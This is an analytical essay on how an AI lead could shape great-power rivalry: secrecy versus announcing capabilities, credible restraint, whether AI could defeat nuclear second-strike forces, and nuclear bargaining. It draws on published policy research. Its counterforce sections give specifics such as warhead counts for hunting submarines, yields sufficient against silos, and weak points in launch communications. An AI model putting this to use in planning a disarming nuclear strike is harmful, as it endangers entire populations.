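A state cannot make a convincing threat with a single software flaw. If it describes the flaw, the rival fixes it, and if it gives no details, the rival may not believe the threat. A leader whose AI has found a thousand flaws can describe ten as proof and keep the rest secret. This works only while the rival lacks a similar AI. In the inequality, s is low for a flaw and high for the AI that found it.

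The case for concealing a lead is clearest in codebreaking, because a rival that learns its code has been broken can switch to another, which the codebreaking agency may not be able to read. A leader has little choice about revealing large factories, since it can hide for a while what they will make but not that it is building them.

The timing of an announcement matters as much as the choice to make one. In the formula for the leader's window, an announcement sets D, the month when the rival notices. A government that announces a weapon three years before it is ready gives its rival three years to prepare. If it waits until the weapon is in the field, D equals C, and the rival still needs R months to respond.

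### What outsiders can see

Public releases are the best evidence of what a company's AI can do, because rivals can test the model themselves. But they can test only what the developer has chosen to sell. Outsiders sometimes learn about unreleased models from their results, as when Anthropic published the attack on lattice cryptography that its unreleased models had found. If Anthropic had not disclosed this, rivals would have had little sign of what those models could do.

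Chip purchases and power use show how much AI a company could run. Anyone with satellite photographs can watch a data center go up and estimate its power use from its cooling equipment, but the photographs don't show what the chips are doing. If a company doubled its research computing by reassigning chips that had been serving customers, the data center would look the same from above, but the company's research would speed up by about 40 percent, assuming that speed grows with the square root of compute.

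Job advertisements can suggest what a laboratory is working on, and researchers who leave may talk about it. A lack of publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Missing publications are less informative now, since AI companies also have commercial reasons not to publish.

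### Why AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 without announcing it. An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days, and Truman announced it publicly within a month. According to a Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials still did not believe it, or did not want to, until they saw more evidence.

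According to the essay, superintelligence would probably give no such clear signal. Governments would probably be slow to accept that it had arrived, and might do so only some time after the fact. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". Unlike a nuclear test, which proves that a bomb works, a high benchmark score leaves people arguing about what the AI could do outside the benchmark.

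This weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons in two ways. A leader might have a dangerous AI for months before its rival realized it, and perhaps before its own government did. A leader would also struggle to prove its advantage by announcing it, because a government without one could say the same thing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leader has a decisive AI weapon. If a leader with the weapon would always announce it, and one without it would bluff half the time, an announcement raises the rival's estimate to only 18 percent. To be more convincing, the leader has to demonstrate some of what the weapon can do, which may help the rival counter it.

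The Modern War Institute essay suggests that uncertainty could encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but could also make a first strike less attractive, since the attacker would not know what it faced. The essay advises American officials to be careful about promising AI wonder weapons, since a boast that gains little at home could frighten two nuclear rivals.

### The announcement of Mythos

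In April 2026 Anthropic revealed the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview but withheld public access to the model, a decision that InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called unusual. The company also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. Restricting access made distillation harder, but every other laboratory could still learn from the announcement that such a model was possible.

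Competitors responded within three months. By late June, Beijing's 360 Security and Tokyo's Sakana AI had launched models that they presented as alternatives (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). They were responding partly to the American export ban, which had created demand for a substitute. The launches don't show that the models were as good.

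China's government became more protective of its own AI. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for technology theft. Concern about Mythos was one of the reasons. In August, Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Beijing was promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model that it could not use.

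Anthropic is a private company, and it was in a public dispute with the Pentagon when it announced Mythos. Rivals may not care much about the distinction between a company and its government. According to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after the company's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go.

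These reactions fit the trade-off. China took Mythos seriously and moved to protect itself, but the reports mention no concession. It is harder to say whether the announcement helped China catch up. CSIS notes that most assessments expected China to have similar models within just under a year, if it did not have them already. Moonshot reached that level in October without having set out to, so China would probably have reached it soon anyway.

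If the United States had kept Mythos entirely secret, it would have had a better weapon for a few months, but it would also have left thousands of flaws in software that Americans use. Disclosure looks like the better choice for a capability that rivals were about to acquire.

### Proving restraint

A leader may also want to show that it will not use its advantage. If China expects American superintelligence to destroy it as an independent state, it might start a war first. Patell and Guest call such destruction "trampling" and ask how the United States could credibly promise not to do it. This restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a very damaging war less likely, and it does not require giving up the AI.

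Promising restraint is difficult because a decisive advantage would change the government that made the promise. A penalty for breaking it might look large today but be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The next president might have different aims, and the current president's aims might change once domination became easy.

Patell and Guest use a game to compare kinds of promises. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China does not know which. China sees whether the United States sends a signal of restraint, then decides whether to attack. If China doesn't attack, the United States gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, each side loses 20 in a preventive war, and China will attack unless it sees a signal.

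| Signal | Restrained government's payoff | Aggressive government's payoff if it later exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None, so China attacks | −20 | – |
| Spend 10 now | −10 | 90 |
| Lose 10 if it breaks its promise | 0 | 90 |
| Lose 110 if it breaks its promise | 0 | −10 |

Spending money up front does not show China whether a government is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive government would also pay 10 for a chance at 100. Raising the amount to 25 makes the problem worse, since a restrained government would then prefer war while an aggressive one would still pay. Only a penalty for breaking the promise can work, and it has to be at least as large as the prize. If the prize is 100 and the penalty is 110, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word.

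Ordinary penalties are much smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if it seemed to benefit them. Other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting something valuable in escrow, with a third party that would return it only if the United States kept its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the United States might capture the chips in the same operation, and it might no longer need them once it had the weapons they had helped design.

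Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and automatic systems that would disable American assets after an American first strike. Either side could try to fool the sensors. China would also need proof that the United States was not building ordinary weapons elsewhere. They acknowledge that these ideas are far outside normal national security policy.

The more modest near-term proposals are regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, rules telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and more congressional control over the use of force. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI first strike could fall outside that definition because it might take an hour and involve no soldiers. Some reassurances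 could backfire by revealing too much. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were close.

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be very hard to make if China were sure that the United States was about to get a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. A promise becomes more feasible if China is unsure, which they consider more realistic. Suppose China would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 in a preventive war. By the game's logic, it should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. If China is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, Washington has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 20 percent. If China thinks the chance of such an advantage is only 30 percent, it can tolerate a chance of misuse of up to 67 percent.

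Weisiger would put the chance of a decisive advantage very low. He expects policymakers who agree with him to see little reason for secrecy or preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence at all. The calculation suggests that complete trust is unnecessary. Modest measures could be enough to prevent an attack while the leader's prospects are uncertain, but they would be least effective just before a breakthrough, when they would be most needed.

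Concealing a lead also makes it harder to reassure a rival. To trust a promise about how the United States will use its AI, China needs some confidence that the United States isn't hiding better AI. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out secret data centers. Inspectors could count chips without seeing the algorithms, so the United States might keep most of its technical secrets. But a chip count would not reveal a much more efficient algorithm.

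## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

China does not need an American promise of restraint as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. A rival trying to take this capability away would probably begin with a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

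On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the enemy's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or intercept them after launch. A real attack would probably combine these methods, since success with one makes up for failures with another.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) hold that whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent matters more than who builds AGI first. If nuclear arsenals stay safe, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but if AI makes them vulnerable, the race is dangerous whoever wins it.

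### Submarines

A missile submarine hides in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose dozens of cities.

The US Navy was once good at finding Soviet submarines. They were noisy, and to reach the Atlantic they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid underwater microphones. In the mid-1980s the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were", according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability since.

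AI might restore the ability to detect submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones, but each has physical limits. Satellite lasers can detect a submarine down to about 200 meters, but not through clouds or ice. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at 6 kilometers would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to work at 60.

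An attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. The next table is for a submarine moving at 10 miles an hour in an unknown direction.

| Time since last sighting | Area to cover (square miles) | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 | 1 |
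| 30 minutes | 79 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 314 | 20 |
| 6 hours | 11,310 | 711 |

China has about 600 warheads in total, so it could not be sure of destroying even one American submarine six hours after last locating it. Underwater drones could shorten that time by following each submarine, but the submarine could lead them past friendly warships, a practice the Soviets called "delousing". It could also release decoys that play recordings of its own noise.

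Specialists mostly expect submarines to stay hidden. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) points out that the sensors and drones that threaten submarines can also protect them, and he expects submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez finds that only AI analysis of passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

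Some analysts disagree. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Gottemoeller warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was making all arsenals harder to hide and protect. Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for applying this claim to American submarines.

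Forecasts of 20 years or more assume that research continues at roughly its usual speed. If an AI did 20 years of sonar research in two years, those forecasts would be much less reassuring, although seawater would still block radar.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. In peacetime they usually keep these launchers in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker could destroy most of them by surprise without having to search for them. The launchers are much harder to hit after they disperse in a crisis.

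Radar satellites can detect truck-mounted missile launchers at night and through clouds. They now pass over a given region about every half hour, which leaves crews time to move the launchers between shelters. A larger fleet could monitor the region continuously, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. AI could pick out the launchers among ordinary trucks and greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb.

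Many countermeasures against the tracking of mobile missile launchers are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras. Crews can also drive faster, and in open country, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last seen. With nine convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker has to watch, and perhaps strike, 1,000 vehicles to destroy 100 launchers.

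The attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gas leaking from the mesh. The defender could then build sealed tunnels or use electric trucks, which would cost far more. Pimpale notes that this would turn a cheap mobile force into something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. But he estimates that the defender could put up simple mesh and decoys within months. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, thinks most researchers vastly underestimate how hard launchers are to track, because they assume the crews operate them badly.

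### Silos

Silos are in known locations, so their missiles depend on thick concrete and a quick launch to survive an attack. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made concrete much less useful. Pimpale reports their estimate that a 5-kiloton warhead is enough to destroy a silo if the missile carrying it typically lands within 50 meters of its target. If it typically lands within 10 to 15 meters, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

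Greater accuracy could also make leaders more willing to consider an attack, because it allows smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from 500-kiloton explosions at American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks very small warheads could reduce the deaths from an entire counterforce strike to tens of thousands. AI could increase accuracy by improving guidance software, though accuracy was already rising before modern AI.

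A country can still launch its silo-based missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, which is known as launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, and Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 to react. Russia and China have both moved toward launch on warning in recent years. This policy protects the missiles, but leaders have to rely on sensors that might be wrong.

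### Command networks

An attacker could try to stop anyone from ordering a launch instead of targeting the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI could help find flaws in its software or track mobile command posts. It would help much less against a bunker 700 meters underground, which might survive a direct nuclear hit.

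Communication with submarines looks more fragile. The United States sends launch orders to submerged boats by very-low-frequency radio. The transmitters on land are easy targets, and the backup transmitters on aircraft are about a ninth as powerful. The aircraft stopped flying around the clock in 1991, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground.

Nuclear forces might retaliate even after losing contact with the capital. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders had been killed. Winter-Levy describes the system as automatic, while Pimpale cites evidence that it only passed launch authority to officers in a bunker.

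Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are not connected to a network and can work with technology from the 1950s. An attacker also cannot test its malware on the real command system, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a war. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. The delay could still help the attacker by giving it more time to find launchers and submarines.

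### Missile defense and Golden Dome

The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If it fired four at each warhead, and their failures were independent, it would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.45⁴) of stopping each one. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 percent.

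President Trump ordered a much larger system in January 2025, as the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* recounts. Now called Golden Dome, it is meant to include interceptors in orbit that hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it can release several warheads and many decoys. At any moment, most of these interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile.

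AI could make interceptors cheaper and better at telling warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from watching enemy missile tests, and the enemy could hide its decoys or make them behave misleadingly in those tests. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defenses that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

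Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker could have no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of failing against each launcher.

Missile defense has the same problem. If ten warheads survive and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of intercepting each, the chance that none lands is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

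Combining a strike with missile defense greatly improves the chance that no warhead lands. If each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead, a 99 percent effective strike and a 90 percent effective defense make that chance about 90 percent. With ten warheads per missile, it falls to 52 percent.

Real failures often occur together. The same kind of netting may cover all the launchers, or a leaked plan may warn every crew at once. In each row of the next table, about one launcher survives on average, but the chance of destroying every launcher differs greatly between rows.

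| How failures occur | Chance that no launcher survives | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | Usually one to three survive |
| A hidden countermeasure works one time in ten | 81% | Usually about nine survive if it works |
| All together | 99% | All 100 survive |

In the middle row, the strike has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher if the countermeasure fails and a 91 percent chance if it works. Linked failures make a perfect strike more likely but the bad outcomes much worse. They also make the odds harder to know, because the attacker has to estimate the chance of a mistake that would affect the whole plan. Interceptors have the same weakness if they share software that a new decoy can fool.

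### The case for a disarming strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make all this feasible by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things an attacker has to do at the same time:

1. prevent the enemy from launching on warning
2. find and destroy its submarines
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers
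4. destroy its silos
5. intercept any missiles that survive
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

He thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

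Pimpale expects AI to lower these costs because aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. Parts can be expensive for similar reasons. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 even though its components cost a few thousand. Military products also need security paperwork and workers with security clearances, whereas an AI would need clearance only once. He does not assume any progress in robotics.

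The leader could then build several huge systems at once. Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, laser satellites would look for submarines near the surface, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites detected. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be kept in orbit to stop missiles that survived the first strike. Accurate missiles with tiny warheads would kill far fewer civilians, which would weaken the nuclear taboo.

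In his longer essay, Pimpale imagines 100,000 orbiting interceptors, each weighing about a ton. Each would cost $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, so all of them together would cost $20 billion. He also expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. He thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could complete the project in two to five years.

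A superpower could probably afford the orbiting fleet even if Pimpale is much too optimistic. The fleet would cost $260 billion if each interceptor cost $1 million to build and launches cost about $1,600 per kilogram, as they do today. That is less than a third of one year's American defense budget. His argument that AI would reverse the cost-exchange ratio is weaker.

Research and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly, so making them free would cut total costs by a factor of two or three. Cheaper parts and mass production could bring the tenfold reduction he forecasts, but that would lower the price of a $10 million interceptor only to $1 million, the same as the missile. The $100,000 interceptor in his example requires a hundredfold reduction.

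The ratio is worse for interceptors in orbit. Pimpale acknowledges that if stopping one missile takes a fleet of 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten fired together from one place takes 100,000. At his prices, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the defender $1 million to build and the attacker $2 billion to counter. A missile submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles and can fire about one a minute. Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem but must deal with decoys and multiple warheads.

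### What the defender could do in the meantime

Launching 100,000 one-ton interceptors would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tons. At one flight a day, the launches would take almost three years, and everybody would see them. Pimpale thinks a state could hide some of its preparations, for example by adding radar to communications satellites, but he accepts that it could not hide a large missile defense.

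A country could build many warheads in three years. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, or nearly 80 a year. At that rate, China would add about 240 more in the three years the attacker took to fill its orbits. Pimpale estimates that new submarines take at least five to seven years, so a country short of time would add silos, launchers and decoys instead.

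Pimpale responds that an attacker with better AI could keep improving its systems faster than the defender could respond. This is plausible for software, but a countermeasure can be much simpler than the system it defeats, and it does not have to work perfectly. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

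A defender that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities, though nobody outside Russia has verified most of its claimed abilities. Winter-Levy also mentions smuggled weapons. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, in the most extreme case, a state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defense could not prevent this, but the state would also be threatening its own people and every neutral country.

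### A leader who is told that success is certain

Even if the attacker's AI estimated a 99 percent chance that no warhead would get through, a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a plan that nobody had tested as a whole.

If the president thinks retaliation would be ten times as bad as dominance would be good, the attack makes sense only if its chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The AI's estimate of 99 percent is well above that. But if the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that the AI has missed something that would ruin the plan, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, which is too low to justify an attack.

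This calculation compares an attack with continued peace. A president who already expected a nuclear war might attack even with poor odds, because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way. Most academic experts think the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty matters little for deterrence, since a few surviving weapons could still do more harm than any leader would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by the Japanese defense institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school that goes further and expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly.

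A disarming strike is least tempting in calm times, when the enemy's launchers are in their garrisons. It becomes more tempting in a crisis, but by then the launchers have probably dispersed and more submarines have gone to sea.

### How much depends on the speed of AI

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. D + R, the time by which the rival has a countermeasure, is the part of the formula for the leader's window that matters most for nuclear deterrence, because acquiring the attacker's sensors would not hide the rival's own missiles.

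Suppose a radar satellite fleet takes 36 months to build. If the rival notices after 12 months and needs six more to cover the roads its launchers use, it finishes 18 months before the fleet is complete. Now suppose the leader's AI learns to find launchers in images that its existing satellites already collect, and analysts can use it after one month. If the rival responds on the same schedule, its launchers are exposed for 17 months. It might take even longer to notice, since nothing visible has changed. A breakthrough in analyzing existing data therefore looks more dangerous than a large construction project, though it would also have to expose the rival's submarines to defeat the deterrent.

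Pimpale's cost argument works only if the AI lead lasts, because he assumes that AI makes the attacker's weapons cheaper while the defender's stay expensive. With a lead of four to nine months, the defender would have equally good AI long before the attacker finished building. If AI then cut both sides' costs tenfold, the attacker's interceptors would cost $1 million each and the defender's missiles $100,000, so an interceptor would again cost ten times as much as a missile.

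His mid-2030s date assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of recent years. If Amodei is right that progress has become much faster, the necessary AI could arrive sooner. The satellites would still need factories and launches, so the date for the whole system would move up by less unless AI sped those up too.

The skeptics' case is weakest if an intelligence explosion takes only weeks or months. Lalwani accepts that this could change the calculation. Winter-Levy expects some limits to remain even then, because armed forces would have to test the technology and rewrite their plans, and leaders would have to be willing to use it.

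*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to improve its own AI and find new ways to retaliate. By this reasoning, China is probably safe because it has a strong AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but may waste the time this gives it, and smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable. The essay may be too pessimistic about Russia, which can download open-weight models only a few months behind the best, although it lacks the chips to run them on a large scale.

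### The danger before anything is built

A state that fears losing its deterrent may act long before the threat is real. Pimpale expects governments to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and threaten each other's satellites and chip industries. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Smaller nuclear powers may feel the most pressure. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that they would "go early and go massively" for fear of losing their weapons.

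Even a regional missile defense system may make a nuclear power worry about its deterrent. When the United States deployed one, THAAD, in South Korea, it said the purpose was to stop North Korean missiles. China protested strongly, partly because it feared the system could help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

Some protective measures would make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Either step would make killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but it would also create more ways to launch by mistake.

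False warnings of attack have come close to causing nuclear retaliation before. Around 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night reporting that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds.

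Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a launch. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 33 percent. If shorter decision times double the risk per alarm, the 20-year chance rises to 56 percent. These numbers are invented and probably much too high, but a country that shortens its decision times to protect its missiles from attack could increase its total danger in this way.

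Pimpale suggests a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. He doubts that the leading country would sign it, since only the country that is behind would gain. His doubt seems too pessimistic while the outcome is uncertain, because the leading country's own cities would be at risk if its rival launched by mistake. Lalwani recommends steps that need no treaty, such as searching nuclear command systems for flaws that AI could exploit.

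## Whether superiority brings political control

If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, a country that leads in AI will still have to bargain for what it wants from China or Russia. It may have better drones, hackers and factories, but it cannot safely use all these advantages against a rival that could destroy its cities. It can use them much more freely against a country without nuclear weapons, where the harder task is getting people to obey after their army has lost.

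### Bargaining between nuclear powers

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are much stronger. Yet Winter-Levy pointed out on 80,000 Hours that the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. He says disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take greater risks.

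A simple calculation shows why strength matters so little. Suppose a state gains V if its rival backs down, gains nothing if it backs down itself, and loses N in a nuclear war. It should hold out as long as the chance that this leads to war is below V/(V + N). Suppose also that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that the disputed territory is worth 10 to Washington and 50 to Moscow. Washington should then accept a risk of up to about 1 percent and Moscow almost 5 percent, and doubling the American economy would change neither figure.

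The war in Ukraine fits this pattern. The United States sent weapons and intelligence but no troops, and it refused to enforce a no-fly zone. The same fear restrained Russia, which did not bomb the depots in Poland that supplied Ukraine.

Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to the loser of an AI race. If the United States lost, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose "the power to police the globe". They expect an AI superpower to start many more proxy wars, perhaps without much increase in the risk of nuclear war. That seems too hopeful, because if each of 20 such wars carried a 1 percent risk of going nuclear, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 percent.

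### Whether more nuclear weapons help

An AI leader could also use its factories to build a larger nuclear arsenal or an imperfect missile defense. Political scientists disagree about whether this would help it win concessions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that it would, because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a higher risk of one. In the example above, if superiority cut American losses from 1,000 to 200, Washington would accept almost the same 5 percent risk as Moscow. Kroenig studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength.

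In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined more than 200 threats meant to make another state change its behavior. Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 30 percent for other states. They argue that this is because nuclear threats are hard to believe when the state making them only wants something it has long lived without. Pakistan would like all of Kashmir, for example, but has survived for decades without it.

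Sechser and Fuhrmann also reviewed the 20 crises behind Kroenig's result. The side with more nuclear weapons won only ten, which they compare to a coin flip. This comparison is misleading because most of the other crises had no winner. By their own table, the side with fewer weapons won outright only twice, in the Berlin crisis of 1961 and in Angola. Their stronger criticism is that some of the ten victories were successes for deterrence, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995, when China did not attack Taiwan. These cases provide little evidence of whether a superior state can make a rival give something up.

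Kroenig noticed that, in Sechser and Fuhrmann's tables, a threat is more likely to work the weaker the threatening state is in conventional forces. He considers this a sign of biased data. It could also mean that strong states often get what they want without making a threat, so only their hardest cases appear in the data.

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found that this kind of selection matters in nuclear crises. The state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win when the two arsenals were similar in size, but had no advantage when they were very unequal. A state with a tiny arsenal usually gives in before a crisis begins. If it does not, it probably believes its survival is at stake, and it will run great risks. A state with an AI lead would face such an opponent in a crisis with North Korea.

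The evidence is also thin. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more weapons. But they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

Explicit nuclear threats are rarer still. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count only ten since 1945 that demanded a change in the status quo, and judge that three plausibly succeeded. They argue that extra weapons don't matter when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack. But a large nuclear advantage can matter when it surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945, because the target entered the conflict without taking it into account.

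If the same is true of AI, a leader would gain more from a weapon it revealed during a crisis than from one its rival already knew about. A rival that knew about the weapon beforehand could avoid the crisis, and one that entered anyway would be unusually determined. But a surprise could also make the rival fear for its nuclear forces, and that is when pressing a demand is most dangerous.

### Limited wars under a nuclear shield

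A stronger state could seize a small objective with conventional forces, without threatening nuclear war, and leave its rival to decide whether to escalate. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that this works only if the attacker has a military option strong enough to succeed but limited enough to keep the risk of escalation tolerable. The attacker also needs nuclear forces that would survive an attack, so that the rival's threats to escalate are hard to believe.

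The article identifies 13 demands between nuclear powers that relied at least partly on threats of limited conventional success. Five of them worked, and all five met both conditions. (Two of the other eight concern the war in Ukraine, which had not ended when the article appeared.)

India's experience shows how much the limits matter. In early 1999, when India and Pakistan each had about eight nuclear warheads, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts 8 to 12 kilometers inside Indian-controlled Kashmir. India's leaders decided to retake the posts without crossing the Line of Control, the boundary between the two countries' parts of Kashmir. They sent in aircraft only after the army pleaded for them, and kept the aircraft on the Indian side too. The plan worked, and on July 4 Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

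After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilized its army and demanded that Pakistan extradite 20 people and stop militants from entering Kashmir. The conventional military balance had hardly changed, but the article finds that India no longer had an option that was both limited and effective, and that its demands failed. India was trying to make another government police its own militants, which is a much larger task than driving troops off a ridge.

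AI could give the leading state more options for limited military action, such as a drone strike that destroys one base in an hour and then stops. It could also make rivals less likely to believe that an action will stay limited. A rival has to assume that sensors able to find its tanks might also find its mobile missiles, so it may see a small operation as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

### Many small demands

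The leader could also make small demands, one at a time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this salami-slicing. No single demand would be worth fighting a nuclear war over, but together the demands could take away most of what the rival has.

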